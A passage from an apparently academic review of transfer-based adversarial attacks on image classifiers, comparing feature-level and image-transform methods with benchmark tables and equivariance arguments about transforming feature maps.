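The mixing resembles Clean Feature Mixup, except that each image receives only its own clean features. If u is a current value, v the clean value in the same place and η a random ratio between 0 and 0.2, then the mixed value is:

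$$(1-\eta)\,u + \eta\,v = v + (1-\eta)(u - v)$$

The right-hand side shows that mixing only shrinks the difference the attack made, by 10% on average and at most 20%. If the attack raised a value from 2 to 6 and η is 0.1, mixing lowers it to 5.6.

Wang and colleagues computed untargeted attacks on three surrogates (ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and Inception-ResNet-v2) and averaged the results. They compared their method with Ghost Networks, among others:

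| Basic attack and targets | No feature changes (%) | Ghost Networks (%) | Diversified features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, nine ordinary models | 45.2 | 57.7 | 61.1 |
| Diverse Inputs, nine ordinary models | 53.4 | 70.5 | 74.4 |
| Diverse Inputs, eight defences | 43.1 | 33.5 | 56.2 |

Ghost Networks improved attacks on ordinary models but weakened attacks on defended ones. The method disturbs features throughout the network because Li and colleagues held that changing only the later layers doesn't improve transfer. Wang and colleagues took the opposite view, but their own tests only partly support it. Changing the last sixth of the layers helped a good deal, but success kept rising as they included more layers, up to the last five-sixths. It fell only when they also changed the earliest layers. The last five-sixths of a network includes much more than what people usually call high-level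 features.

They also tried stronger changes. Attack success peaked at a maximum mixing ratio of about 0.2 and with 10% of values replaced, then fell beyond that. They attribute the drop to inaccurate gradients, the same harm that Byun and colleagues expected from excessive disturbance.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues confirms that the method helps, but makes it look less impressive. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raises the momentum attack's average from 38.3% to 49.4%, about the same as Diverse Inputs and barely above the 49.2% reached by just adding random noise to feature maps. Another method, Intermediate-Level Perturbation Decay, also mixes an image's current and clean features and averages 63.3%, so the 2023 version left room for improvement.

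### The feature transformation method of 2022

Xu, Hu and Yin (2022) proposed a more general method in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Feature Transformation*. At each step, the attacker transforms the features several times, computes a gradient for each transformation, and moves the pixels according to the average. This takes more computation than a single random change.

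Xu, Hu and Yin tried five transformation strategies, numbered I to V. The table gives average untargeted success rates from an Inception-v3 surrogate on three related networks:

| Strategy | With momentum (%) | With scaled copies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No feature transformation | 51.3 | 36.4 |
| I | 55.8 | 42.4 |
| II | 52.6 | 37.6 |
| III | 54.8 | 43.2 |
| IV | 53.6 | 42.7 |
| V | 56.5 | 41.9 |

All five strategies helped, though strategy II added only about one point in either column. The best strategy depended on the basic attack. Xu, Hu and Yin seem to have used strategy III for their main comparisons, since its figures also appear there.

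Those comparisons use four networks, each serving as the surrogate for attacks on the other three. Transforming the features raised average success from 52.1% to 56.9% with momentum, from 51.5% to 58.6% with scaled copies, and from 61.2% to 63.4% with Admix. With Diverse Inputs, the gain was about five points. Only one of the 48 individual results got worse, by 0.1 points.

The order of the gains was different on CIFAR-10, where feature transformation added about seven points to Admix and less than two to the momentum attack. The earlier small gain with Admix is therefore weak evidence that mixing images and transforming features do much the same job.

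Part of the gain with Diverse Inputs could come from averaging alone, if the attacker resizes the image again for each gradient. Averaging alone can't explain the gain with momentum, because without random changes to the image or the features, all the gradients in a step would be identical and averaging them would have no effect.

### Whether altered features work like extra models

The benchmark also makes it possible to compare altered features with real additional networks. One of its attacks uses four surrogates at once: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The table compares success on the nine remaining targets (four transformers and five defended systems). All the attacks use momentum.

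| Attack | Surrogate | Average success on nine targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | ResNet-50 | 27.7 |
| Diversified features | ResNet-50 | 38.5 |
| Diverse Inputs | ResNet-50 | 39.2 |
| Momentum only | Four networks | 52.2 |
| Image blocks shuffled and rotated | ResNet-50 | 64.4 |

Diversifying the features of one network achieves a little under half the gain from adding three real networks. That is a good result for so little computation, but far from a full substitute for real networks. Ghost Networks also lag behind other ensemble attacks in the benchmark, which attributes this mainly to a lack of diversity among the variants.

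The attack in the last row counts against the claim that attackers need to alter the surrogate itself. It cuts the image into blocks, shuffles and rotates them, and combines the gradients from several such images. It outperforms the attack on four networks without changing the network. Image transforms can apparently vary the gradient just as well as changes to the surrogate, if they are strong enough and the attacker averages over several copies.

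### Whether the results refute the warning

These methods are further evidence against a broad reading of Byun and colleagues' warning. But the warning was about conventional image transforms, and most of the operations tested here are different or much milder:

| Operation on features | Closest equivalent on an image | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour swaps | Swapping adjacent pixels | 40% of channels entirely; in the rest, all values and their rough positions |
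| Random shuffling | Scattering the pixels | 70% of channels entirely; in the rest, the values but not their positions |
| Replacing values with the mean | Greying out scattered pixels | 90% of the values in each layer, and their positions |
| Mixing in an image's own clean features | Weakening the attack's change to the image | All positions, and at least 80% of the attack's effect on each value |

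Yuan and colleagues list resizing, shifting, scaling, cropping and mixing as the fixed transforms that attacks apply to images. Mixing has a direct counterpart in feature maps. So does scaling, which dims an image, since Ghost Networks multiply skip connections by random factors. But the Feature Permutation Attack, Diversifying the High-level Features and Ghost Networks do not resize, shift, crop or rotate whole feature maps. Xu, Hu and Yin were interested in transformations that preserve the network's accuracy, so their results also provide little evidence about transforms strong enough to disrupt it.

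Unlike permutation, the missing transforms move everything together. Shifting an image by ten pixels, for example, keeps the parts of an object in the same arrangement. Permutation moves some channels and leaves the others in place, which breaks up the combination of responses at each cell. Shifting a whole feature map might therefore do less damage in this respect than swapping neighbours in half of its channels.

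Wu and Luo's ablation partly supports the warning, because random shuffling stops working well when it affects many channels. But shuffling destroys the arrangement of values within each channel, while resizing and shifting largely preserve it. The failure of shuffling on many channels therefore does not show that resizing and shifting would fail too.

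## The view that the image should be transformed and the features only read

An attacker can apply every transform to the image and use the unaltered feature maps only to help decide what to attack. A dimmed or partly masked photograph of a dog still shows a dog, which anyone can check by looking. It is much harder to tell whether a shifted or masked feature map still represents a dog.

The attacker changes the loss instead of the surrogate. In *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, He, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that attacking intermediate features reduces overfitting to the class scores. They also argue that an attack should concentrate on the object, because the object's features are more alike across networks than the background's.

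### The Feature Importance-aware Attack

Most recent work of this kind builds on the Feature Importance-aware Attack of 2021. The first of its two stages estimates how much each feature in one chosen layer supports the correct class. The attacker makes several copies of the image, masks random pixels in each, and averages the gradients at that layer. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) runs the attack with 30 copies and masks 30% of the pixels.

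In the second stage, these averages serve as weights in the loss:

$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial s_y(M_n(x))}{\partial \varphi(M_n(x))} \qquad\qquad L(x_t) = \sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x_t)$$

Here Mₙ is the nth random mask, φ is the part of the surrogate up to the chosen layer, and s_y is the raw score of the correct class. The sum on the right runs over every channel and cell. The attacker changes the pixels step by step to minimize L. This lowers features with positive weights, which support the correct class, and raises those with negative weights.

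(He and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both write the training loss where this formula has the score. If that loss is cross-entropy, minimising L would help the classifier, so the weights need the opposite sign.)

As an example, take a layer with two channels of one cell each, and three masked copies:

| | Gradient, copy 1 | Gradient, copy 2 | Gradient, copy 3 | Weight | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
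| Channel A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Channel B | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 |

The loss is 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.9. Lowering channel A by one unit reduces the loss by 0.6, while doing the same to channel B reduces it by only 0.1. B looked more important than A on the first copy alone, but B's gradient depends heavily on which pixels are missing, so most of it cancels out in the average. Averaging over masked copies is meant to remove the surrogate's peculiarities in this way and leave the features that consistently matter.

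This approach never changes the feature map, so there is no disturbed surrogate whose gradients might mislead the attack. The second stage doesn't need the layers after the chosen one.

### Improving the weights

The weights describe the original image, but the image changes at every step. He and colleagues therefore recompute them each time, on 30 newly masked copies, and keep a running total:

$$w_{t+1} = \lambda\, w_t + \frac{G_t}{\lVert G_t \rVert_1}$$

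Gₜ is the average gradient at the current step. Setting λ to 1.1 makes older gradients count for more as the attack goes on. After ten steps, the gradient from the unattacked image has about 2.4 times the weight of the latest one. Values of λ between 1.0 and 1.5 worked best in tests, so the early gradients seem to remain useful. One reason may be that the surrogate soon stops recognising the object.

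In 2022, this method averaged 86.2% success on nine ordinary networks with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, about nine points more than the Feature Importance-aware Attack. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it averaged 97.7%, a gain of less than two points. Both averages include results on the surrogate itself. But a ten-step attack needs 300 masked copies instead of 30.

Other successors keep the weights fixed but calculate them differently. The Random Patch Attack masks square patches of several sizes instead of single pixels. The Neuron Attribution-based Attack adds up gradients along a path of images to estimate how much each feature contributes to the output.

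### SAFER

Luo and colleagues changed the image transforms instead. They noticed that masking and dimming mostly affect an image's content, such as objects and their parts, which they associate with low frequencies (gradual changes across the image). But convolutional networks also rely on high frequencies, which carry textures and edges. Their method, SAFER, disturbs both when it computes the weights.

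It first divides the image into a 5 by 5 grid and gives each block a 10% chance of being replaced by one from an image of another class. It then converts the image into a spectrum, a grid of numbers giving the strength of each frequency. It rotates a copy of the spectrum by up to 45 degrees either way, adds 40% of the copy to the original, and converts the sum back into an image. The weights are averaged over 30 such images, and the attack then proceeds as before.

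The table gives average success rates calculated from the individual results. The first three columns each cover seven target models, three of them adversarially trained. The last column covers five transformers.

| Attack | Inception-v3 surrogate (%) | ResNet-152 surrogate (%) | VGG-16 surrogate (%) | Inception-v3 surrogate, transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 27.7 | 36.6 | 76.1 | 16.9 |
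| Feature Importance-aware Attack | 59.7 | 64.0 | 93.1 | 42.2 |
| Random Patch Attack | 62.2 | 66.1 | 93.4 | 44.6 |
| Neuron Attribution-based Attack | 62.8 | 69.2 | 90.8 | 46.7 |
| SAFER | 66.2 | 72.3 | 94.5 | 51.0 |

Most of the gain comes from using a feature loss at all. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, random masks add 32 points to the momentum attack, and SAFER's more elaborate transforms add another 6.5.

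Luo and colleagues also tested the two transforms separately. On the same seven targets, replacing blocks averaged 48.6%, mixing the spectrum averaged 60.8%, and doing both averaged 66.1%. Replacing blocks alone is therefore worse than masking random pixels at finding important features, even though it disturbs the content more. Mixing the spectrum alone is about as good as masking. Combining the two transforms is clearly better than using either alone, which supports disturbing both kinds of information.

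The attacker can also transform the image again at each step. When Luo and colleagues combined the feature losses with these transformations, SAFER still beat the next best loss by 3.9 points with Diverse Inputs and 3.0 points with Admix.

### What image transforms do inside a network

Transforming only the image also changes the feature maps, because every change to the image passes through the early layers. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, argue that this is central to how transforms work. If two transformed copies look different to a person but produce nearly the same early feature maps, their gradients will also be similar, and the second copy adds little.

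The 2026 revision of Block Stretch and Shrink stretches some blocks of the image and shrinks others, then tilts the whole image in perspective. The 2025 version left out the tilt and attributed the gains to more varied attention maps, which show the parts of the image a network relies on. The revision instead explains the gains through the early layers.

To test it, Liu and colleagues made 21 transformed copies of each of 1,000 images and ran them through a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. In each network, they measured how much the early feature maps differed from copy to copy. They then compared the two sets of differences. A small gap means that the copies differ by similar amounts in both networks, while a high correlation means that the same pairs of copies differ most. The last column shows how often attacks from ResNet-18 fooled the transformer:

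| Image transform | Gap | Correlation | Success on ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched blocks and tilt | 0.055 | 0.92 | 69.1 |
| Several scales and positions (SID) | 0.102 | 0.86 | 62.2 |
| A different transform for each block (SIA) | 0.116 | 0.80 | 47.0 |
| Combined transforms with random perturbation (OPS) | 0.126 | 0.93 | 58.3 |
| Component-wise transformation (CWT) | 0.134 | 0.92 | 58.7 |
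| Elastic warping (DeCoWA) | 0.193 | 0.87 | 53.7 |

(The success rates for SID and CWT come from the appendix. The main results give different figures for both.)

The two transforms with the smallest gaps succeed most often, which fits the explanation. But SIA has the third smallest gap and the lowest success rate, and correlation does not predict success any better. Six transforms are also too few to establish a pattern. Liu and colleagues do not claim that early responses directly cause transfer.

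Even a barely visible transform can change early feature maps. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose*, Wan, Deng and Wang (2025) rotated finished adversarial examples by one degree before passing them to the target model. This raised the success rate by an average of 6.5 points across seven attacks and four surrogates. For example, the success rate of Diverse Inputs with an Inception-ResNet-v2 surrogate rose from 40.5% to 55.6% on an adversarially trained Inception-v3. The gains were largest on adversarially trained targets, while success rates on ordinary targets changed little and sometimes fell.

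To find out why, Wan and colleagues took an adversarial example that fooled this target only after the rotation and compared the target's feature maps with and without the rotation. The maps already differed along the contours of objects in the first convolutional layer, and the researchers suggest that these differences may explain the extra success.

The rotation did not help on CIFAR-10, possibly because the images are so small. A one-degree rotation moves the corner of a 299-pixel image by almost four pixels, but the corner of a 32-pixel image by less than half a pixel.

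This is thin evidence about how attacks should use transforms. Wan and colleagues give a single example, and they looked inside the target model after the attack, not inside the surrogate during it. Rotation may also confuse the target by itself. When they swapped the rows and columns of unattacked images, the seven networks misclassified 43% to 55% of them. They did not report the same check for the one-degree rotation. Still, the example shows that an image can look unchanged to a person and produce visibly different feature maps. Transforming the image makes it easier to judge what a transform means, but doesn't guarantee that the disturbance inside the network will be small.

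### The objection that features should be perturbed directly

The Pixel2Feature Attack, or P2FA (2025), is based on the opposite view. The paper argues that attacks using existing feature losses waste most of their steps, because changing the pixels many times is roughly equivalent to moving the features once in the direction of the weights. P2FA instead moves the features several times, guided by their importance, and then searches for pixels that produce the new features.

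A simplified derivation shows how far this argument holds. Suppose that the surrogate behaves linearly over small distances, so that a pixel change δ alters the features by Aδ, where A is a matrix. The gradient of the weighted loss with respect to the pixels is then Aᵀw, and one signed step changes the features by:

$$\Delta\varphi = -\alpha\, A\,\mathrm{sign}(A^{\top} w)$$

If A and w stay the same throughout the attack, every step is identical, so T steps have the same effect as one step T times as long. Clipping does not change this in the usual untargeted attack, because its ten steps add up to exactly the perturbation limit.

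But that one step does not generally change each feature as its weight specifies. For example, two pixels, p and q, might produce the features u = p + q and v = p. If the weights are 1 for u and 0 for v, the attack should lower only u. The loss is then p + q, and the attack lowers both pixels by α. This lowers u by 2α, as intended, but also lowers v by α.

Real feature maps have the same problem on a larger scale, because neighbouring cells depend on many of the same pixels. In ResNet-50, the feature map after each of the first three stages also contains more numbers than the image, so an attacker who can change only the pixels cannot change all of those numbers independently. This limits P2FA too, because it has to find an image within the pixel limit whose features are close to its target features.

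The assumption that A stays constant is also doubtful, because A changes whenever a ReLU switches on or off, which can happen many times during an attack. The argument applies even less to He and colleagues' method, which updates w at every step. The argument is therefore a reasonable criticism of fixed weights, but it does not prove that steps in pixel space are futile.

### How feature losses compare with image transforms

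The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests both kinds of attack on the same models, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table shows untargeted success rates in per cent. The averages for feature-loss attacks are recalculated here because several of the printed ones differ from the mean of the individual results by up to 2.4 points.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
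| Momentum only | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 38.3 |
| **Feature losses** | | | | |
| Neuron Attribution-based Attack | 61.6 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 40.6 |
| Feature Importance-aware Attack | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 | 41.0 |
| Random Patch Attack | 85.8 | 76.3 | 35.9 | 60.2 |
| P2FA | 97.9 | 84.0 | 43.7 | 69.3 |
| Blackbox Feature-driven Attack | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 71.1 |
| **Image transforms** | | | | |
| Elastic warping | 98.7 | 94.2 | 59.8 | 74.4 |
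| Learned combination of transforms | 95.1 | 90.7 | 63.2 | 76.4 |
| Combined transforms with random perturbation | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 91.2 |

P2FA far outperforms the Feature Importance-aware Attack, so perturbing features directly seems to help. But it isn't necessary, because the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack does slightly better overall than P2FA by improving the weights instead. It calculates them from images produced during an ordinary iterative attack, and uses them to suppress features specific to the surrogate and strengthen those that other networks share.

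The Feature Importance-aware Attack barely improves on momentum here, although it more than doubled the success of attacks crafted on Inception-v3 in tests by Luo and colleagues. The surrogates differ, and the chosen layer may suit one better than the other. Wang and colleagues attribute the wide spread among feature losses mainly to which features each attack selects and how it optimises them. Wang and colleagues did not test SAFER, so its lead over other feature losses has not yet been checked independently.

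Five of the nineteen image transforms in the benchmark beat every feature loss. Reading features may still help, because an attacker can combine an image transform with a feature loss, and the benchmark tests each kind separately. The benchmark also doesn't give every attack the same number of gradients.

Using more transformed copies can make an attack much more successful. When Liu and colleagues raised the number from 21 to 101 for the benchmark's leading transform, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the success rate against the transformer PiT rose from 62.1% to 77.1%. A feature loss with fixed weights needs many copies only once, before the attack begins, so it could compare more favourably if each method used the same amount of computation.

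### Why most feature losses do not suit targeted attacks

All of these results are for untargeted attacks, whereas Byun and colleagues developed Clean Feature Mixup for targeted ones. The Feature Importance-aware Attack and its successors weaken the features that support the correct class, which is enough for an untargeted attack. If the correct class is a dog, suppressing fur and ears may lead one network to predict a cat and another to predict a rug, but a targeted attack has to make both predict the class the attacker chose, such as a teapot.

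If an attacker computes the weights from the teapot's score and maximises the weighted sum, the weights may become misleading long before the image has enough features of a teapot to fool another network. The original image is a picture of a dog with few such features, so its gradients measure how the surrogate responds to small changes in that picture. Recomputing the weights at every step would help, but with the usual 300 steps and 30 masked copies per step, it would take 9,000 gradients per image.

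## Whether moving a feature map matches moving the image

In their warning, Byun and colleagues assume that an operation means something different on a feature map than on an image. For operations that move things around, such as rotating, resizing and shifting, we can largely settle this mathematically by checking whether, for example, rotating a feature map gives the same result as rotating the image and then computing its feature map.

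As before, φ is the part of the surrogate up to the chosen layer, and T is a transform. The attacker needs to know whether this holds:

$$\varphi(T(x)) \overset{?}{=} T(\varphi(x))$$

On the left side, the attacker transforms the image, while on the right they move the cells of its feature map, in the same way in every channel. A shift of 8 pixels in the image becomes a shift of 8 divided by the stride, measured in cells. If the two sides were equal for every image, the later layers would receive the same input either way, and transforming the feature map would be as safe as transforming the image.

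Equivariance is a looser condition. A network is equivariant to T up to a given layer if some fixed operation T′ turns the feature map of any image x into the feature map of T(x):

$$\varphi(T(x)) = T'(\varphi(x))$$

T′ may move cells, mix channels or do both. Equivariance is therefore not enough for an attacker who only moves cells, because T′ must also be the same spatial move as T and leave the channels unchanged.

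### The proof that only shifts carry over

*Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance* (Finnveden, Jansson and Lindeberg, 2020) shows that, in an idealised network, shifting a feature map matches shifting the image, but that most other spatial transforms lack this property. *Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition* (Jansson, Maydanskiy and colleagues, 2020) gives the full proof. The proof treats images and feature maps as continuous and unbounded, so it does not account for strides or borders.

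Shifts carry over to feature maps because a convolution uses the same weights at every position. If the image moves, the responses move with it and keep their values. A ReLU acts on each value separately, so it doesn't change this.

The three-step proof for an affine transform T, such as rotation, scaling or shear, starts with the assumption that some spatial operation S, applied to every channel, satisfies φ(T(x)) = S(φ(x)) for all images x.

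First, S has to equal T. Each value in a feature map depends on a limited region of the image x. If S moved the cells differently from T, the two sides would depend on different regions of x at some position, and changing x in only one of these regions would make the two sides differ.

Second, consider the point that T leaves in place, such as the centre of a rotation, and call it 0. Moving the cells around this point does not change the value there, so for every channel c:

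$$\varphi_c(T(x))(0) = T(\varphi_c(x))(0) = \varphi_c(x)(0)$$

The detector must therefore respond equally to the original and the transformed image. Because it works the same way at every position, this must hold everywhere, so the feature must already be invariant to T.

Third, no useful detector with a limited receptive field is invariant to scaling. Blanking everything outside the receptive field does not affect the response. Repeatedly halving the size of what remains brings the image closer to a blank one, but an invariant detector must keep the same response throughout. Its response to any image must therefore equal its response to a blank image, which makes it useless as a detector. Jansson and colleagues also rule out shears.

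Rotations and reflections are the exception, because feature detectors can be invariant to them. A detector for round spots, for example, responds equally at every angle. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that such features are often undesirable in intermediate layers, especially early ones. They discard the orientation of edges, which later layers tend to need.

The proof reflects two practical problems. First, the response usually moves to another channel. *The problems with using STNs to align CNN feature maps* (2020), a short version of the same study, illustrates this with a network that has one channel for the letter W and another for M. Turning a W upside down makes the M channel respond, and no rearrangement of cells can move that response back to the W channel. Second, the area each cell covers does not change with the transform, so a detector that just covers an object will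 cover only part of it once the image has been enlarged.

### An example with two edge detectors

Take an image of 4 by 4 pixels that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right. One channel, V, detects vertical edges by taking the difference between each pixel and its right neighbour, ignoring the sign. Another, H, detects horizontal edges by doing the same with the pixel below. Over the first three rows and columns, they give:

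$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rotating the image by 90 degrees makes the edge horizontal, so the responses move to the other channel:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

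Rotating the original feature map instead puts the responses in the right cells but leaves them in the wrong channel:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

No image, rotated or not, can produce this last map. If H is zero everywhere, the first three pixels of each row match those of the row below. The first two columns of V would then have to be the same in every row, but here they are 0, 1 and 0 from top to bottom. The later layers therefore receive a combination of responses that never occurred in training.

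The proof for a single layer shows that rotating a feature map is equivalent to rotating both the image and every detector that produced the map. But the later layers still treat the first channel as vertical edges. In this example, swapping the two channels after the rotation repairs the map completely.

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, tested a similar edge detector, the Sobel-X filter, on all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels. They measured how far the outputs for an image and its rotated copy determine each other, on a scale where 1 means completely. For a 90-degree rotation, the Sobel-X filter scored 0.195, while the Laplacian filter, which responds equally at all four orientations, scored 1.

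Sobel-X also scored 1 after a 180-degree rotation, because the rotated map differs from the map of the rotated image only in sign. But with a ReLU after the filter, an attacker who rotated the map without changing the signs would give the later layers quite different responses from those the rotated image would produce.

Trained networks also detect different orientations of a feature in different channels. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, rotated the images, and searched for the channel that best matched each original channel. In the early and middle layers, a different channel usually matched much better than the same channel did. They concluded that such networks learn rotated versions of a feature in different channels more than they learn symmetrical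 features. When they shifted images for a ResNet-44, searching other channels made no difference, which agrees with the proof's exception for shifts.

### Shifts on a coarse grid

Even shifts match only approximately in a real network, because it computes feature maps on a limited grid. The table shows what a shift means after each stage of ResNet-50, for an image 224 pixels wide:

| Location | Grid width (cells) | Stride (pixels) | 8-pixel shift (cells) | Share of the map lost by shifting one cell |
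|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 56 | 4 | 2 | 1.8% |
| After stage 2 | 28 | 8 | 1 | 3.6% |
| After stage 3 | 14 | 16 | 1/2 | 7.1% |
| After stage 4 | 7 | 32 | 1/4 | 14.3% |

After stage 4, shifting the map by one cell discards a seventh of it and corresponds to moving the image by 32 pixels. Dong and colleagues considered image shifts of up to 10 pixels, which is less than a third of a cell at this depth. To imitate such a shift, the attacker has to interpolate, replacing each value with a weighted average of adjacent cells.

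Shifting a feature map by interpolation does not generally give the values the network would compute from the shifted image. Suppose a detector responds with 8 at the third of eight pixels and 0 elsewhere, and a pooling layer keeps the largest value in each group of four. The two pooled cells contain 8 and 0. If the image moves two pixels to the right, the response falls in the second group, so the cells contain 0 and 8. Interpolating the original cells to shift them by the same distance, half a cell, gives 4 and 4.

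In a test by Schlesinger and colleagues, dropping some of a feature map's cells raised the equivariance error by 62%. Smoothing the map first removed most of that increase, so part of the mismatch comes from how a network shrinks its grid and not from what its channels detect.

Borders cause another mismatch. When an attacker crops an image, the network gets no information about the part outside the crop. When they crop a feature map instead, the remaining cells still contain some information about that part because their receptive fields extend into it.

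### Spatial transformer networks

Finnveden and colleagues also tested whether the mismatch matters in practice. A spatial transformer is a module that predicts how an object is rotated, shifted or scaled and tries to undo those changes, so that the rest of the network always receives the object in the same position. Its inventors proposed in 2015 that it could work on feature maps as well as images.

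The first test used handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, which the researchers had randomly rotated, shifted or scaled. The table shows the percentage of digits that each network misclassified, averaged over ten training runs:

| Network | Rotated | Shifted | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spatial transformer | 1.71 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Transforms the image | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Transforms the feature map after the first layer | 1.32 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
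| Transforms the image, guided by first-layer features | 0.98 | 1.13 | 0.82 |

The last two networks use equally deep features to predict the transform, so they differ mainly in what they transform. Transforming the feature map instead of the image lowers accuracy most on rotated digits and almost not at all on shifted ones, as the proof would suggest.

The predicted transforms show the difference more clearly. Random rotations of up to 90 degrees either way have a standard deviation of about 52 degrees. The network that transforms the image with first-layer guidance reduced the spread of the digits' angles to 18.7 degrees, while the one that transforms the feature map left it at 47.2, so it had hardly learned to undo rotations. Both networks corrected shifts well, leaving a spread of little more than one pixel.

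The researchers then used photographed house numbers (the SVHN collection) and images of plankton, with deeper networks. In the table, both columns use features from the same depth to predict the transform, and the figures are again error rates:

| Images | Layers before the prediction | Feature map transformed (%) | Image transformed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3 | 3.70 | 3.54 |
| House numbers | 6 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
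| House numbers | 8 | 4.00 | 3.26 |
| Plankton | 2 | 22.3 | 21.5 |
| Plankton | 4 | 22.5 | 21.5 |
| Plankton | 7 | 22.9 | 21.6 |
| Plankton | 10 | 22.7 | 21.9 |

Transforming the image worked better than transforming the feature map at every depth. On house numbers, transforming the feature map after six or eight layers gave a higher error rate than the 3.88% of the network with no spatial transformer. On plankton, the network that transformed the feature map after two layers learned to turn an example image to a consistent angle but still classified less accurately than the networks that rotated the image, so finding the right angle was not the problem.

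However, transforming a feature map was often better than doing nothing. It lowered the error on all three kinds of altered digits, and on house numbers when applied after three layers. On rotated digits, the module typically shrank the feature map rather than undoing the rotation, and Finnveden and colleagues could not explain why this improved accuracy. They claim only that transforming feature maps has a limited ability to make recognition invariant, not that it can't be useful.

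These networks were also trained on transformed feature maps, so their later layers could adapt to them. An attacker normally uses a surrogate model that is already trained, and its later layers have only received ordinary feature maps.

### Moving cells and mixing channels

An attacker could move the cells and then correct the channels by combining them with a set of small filters. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, showed that this works well on AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers. They learned a set of filters for each layer and each transform.

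To test the correction, they transformed the images, used the correction to undo the transform in the feature map, and let the rest of the network classify the result. AlexNet misclassified 43% of ordinary test images and 75% of images rotated by 90 degrees. The correction reduced the error on rotated images to 44% at the first layer, 47% at the third and 53% at the fifth. The feature maps of rotated images are therefore largely predictable from those of the originals, but the prediction has to mix channels and becomes less accurate with depth.

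Lenc and Vedaldi also counted the channels that hardly need mixing. These are channels that can stand in for their own corrected versions without making the classification much worse. The test seems to come after the cells have moved, so it shows how nearly a purely spatial transform would be enough:

| Layer | Horizontal flip | Rescaling by a factor of √2 | 90-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
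| 1 | 54% | 99% | 44% |
| 2 | 51% | 27% | 11% |
| 3 | 62% | 77% | 31% |
| 4 | 89% | 98% | 26% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 98% | 22% |

In the last two layers, most channels hardly need mixing after a horizontal flip or a moderate rescaling. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that the network learned to be invariant to these changes but did not need to learn this for quarter turns. The proof still holds, because it requires an exact match on every image, but these results make it less of a problem for transfer attacks, since standard image transforms resize and shift much more often than they rotate by large angles.

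AlexNet is an old network, and its results may not hold for current ones. For instance, Bruintjes and colleagues found that the intermediate layers of vision transformers are less equivariant to both shifts and rotations than those of convolutional networks. Even for horizontal flips, *Telling Left from Right* (2023), which matches corresponding points between images using the features of large vision models, computes the features of the flipped image instead of flipping the feature map. The paper's reason is that deep features reflect an object's overall pose, so the flipped image adds information.

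### Flipped and cropped feature maps in object detectors

In *FeatAug-DETR*, Fang, Gao and colleagues (2023) transform whole feature maps without correcting the channels. They train object detectors of the DETR family, in which a convolutional network or vision transformer computes feature maps, a transformer encoder adds information about positions, and a decoder predicts the objects. During training, they pass each feature map to the encoder twice, once unchanged and once flipped or cropped, with the correct object positions changed to match. They treat this as an approximation of transforming the image, which would require computing the feature map again.

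The table shows average precision, a standard score for detectors where 100 is perfect. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training method (ResNet-50) | After 12 epochs | After longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.0 | 49.0 (36 epochs) |
| Feature map flipped | 48.4 | 49.6 (24 epochs) |
| Feature map cropped | 48.1 | 49.6 (24 epochs) |
| Feature map flipped and cropped | 48.7 | 49.9 (24 epochs) |
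| Image transformed | 46.7 | 50.0 (48 epochs) |
| Feature map flipped after the encoder | 46.5 | not reported |

Transforming feature maps needed half as many epochs as transforming images to reach almost the same final score, though each epoch takes longer. The result depended on where in the network the map was transformed, and flipping it after the encoder lowered the score below that of standard training. Fang and colleagues explain that the encoder has already added positional information by then, so a flip gives the decoder the wrong positions.

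Cropping caused its own problem because the method enlarges the cropped region by interpolation, which blurs it. Fang and colleagues call the difference between blurred and ordinary maps a "domain gap", the Byun group's term for the difference between images and features. Without any correction for this gap, the method scored 49.2, slightly better than standard training. Giving the cropped maps their own small learned layers raised the score to 49.6.

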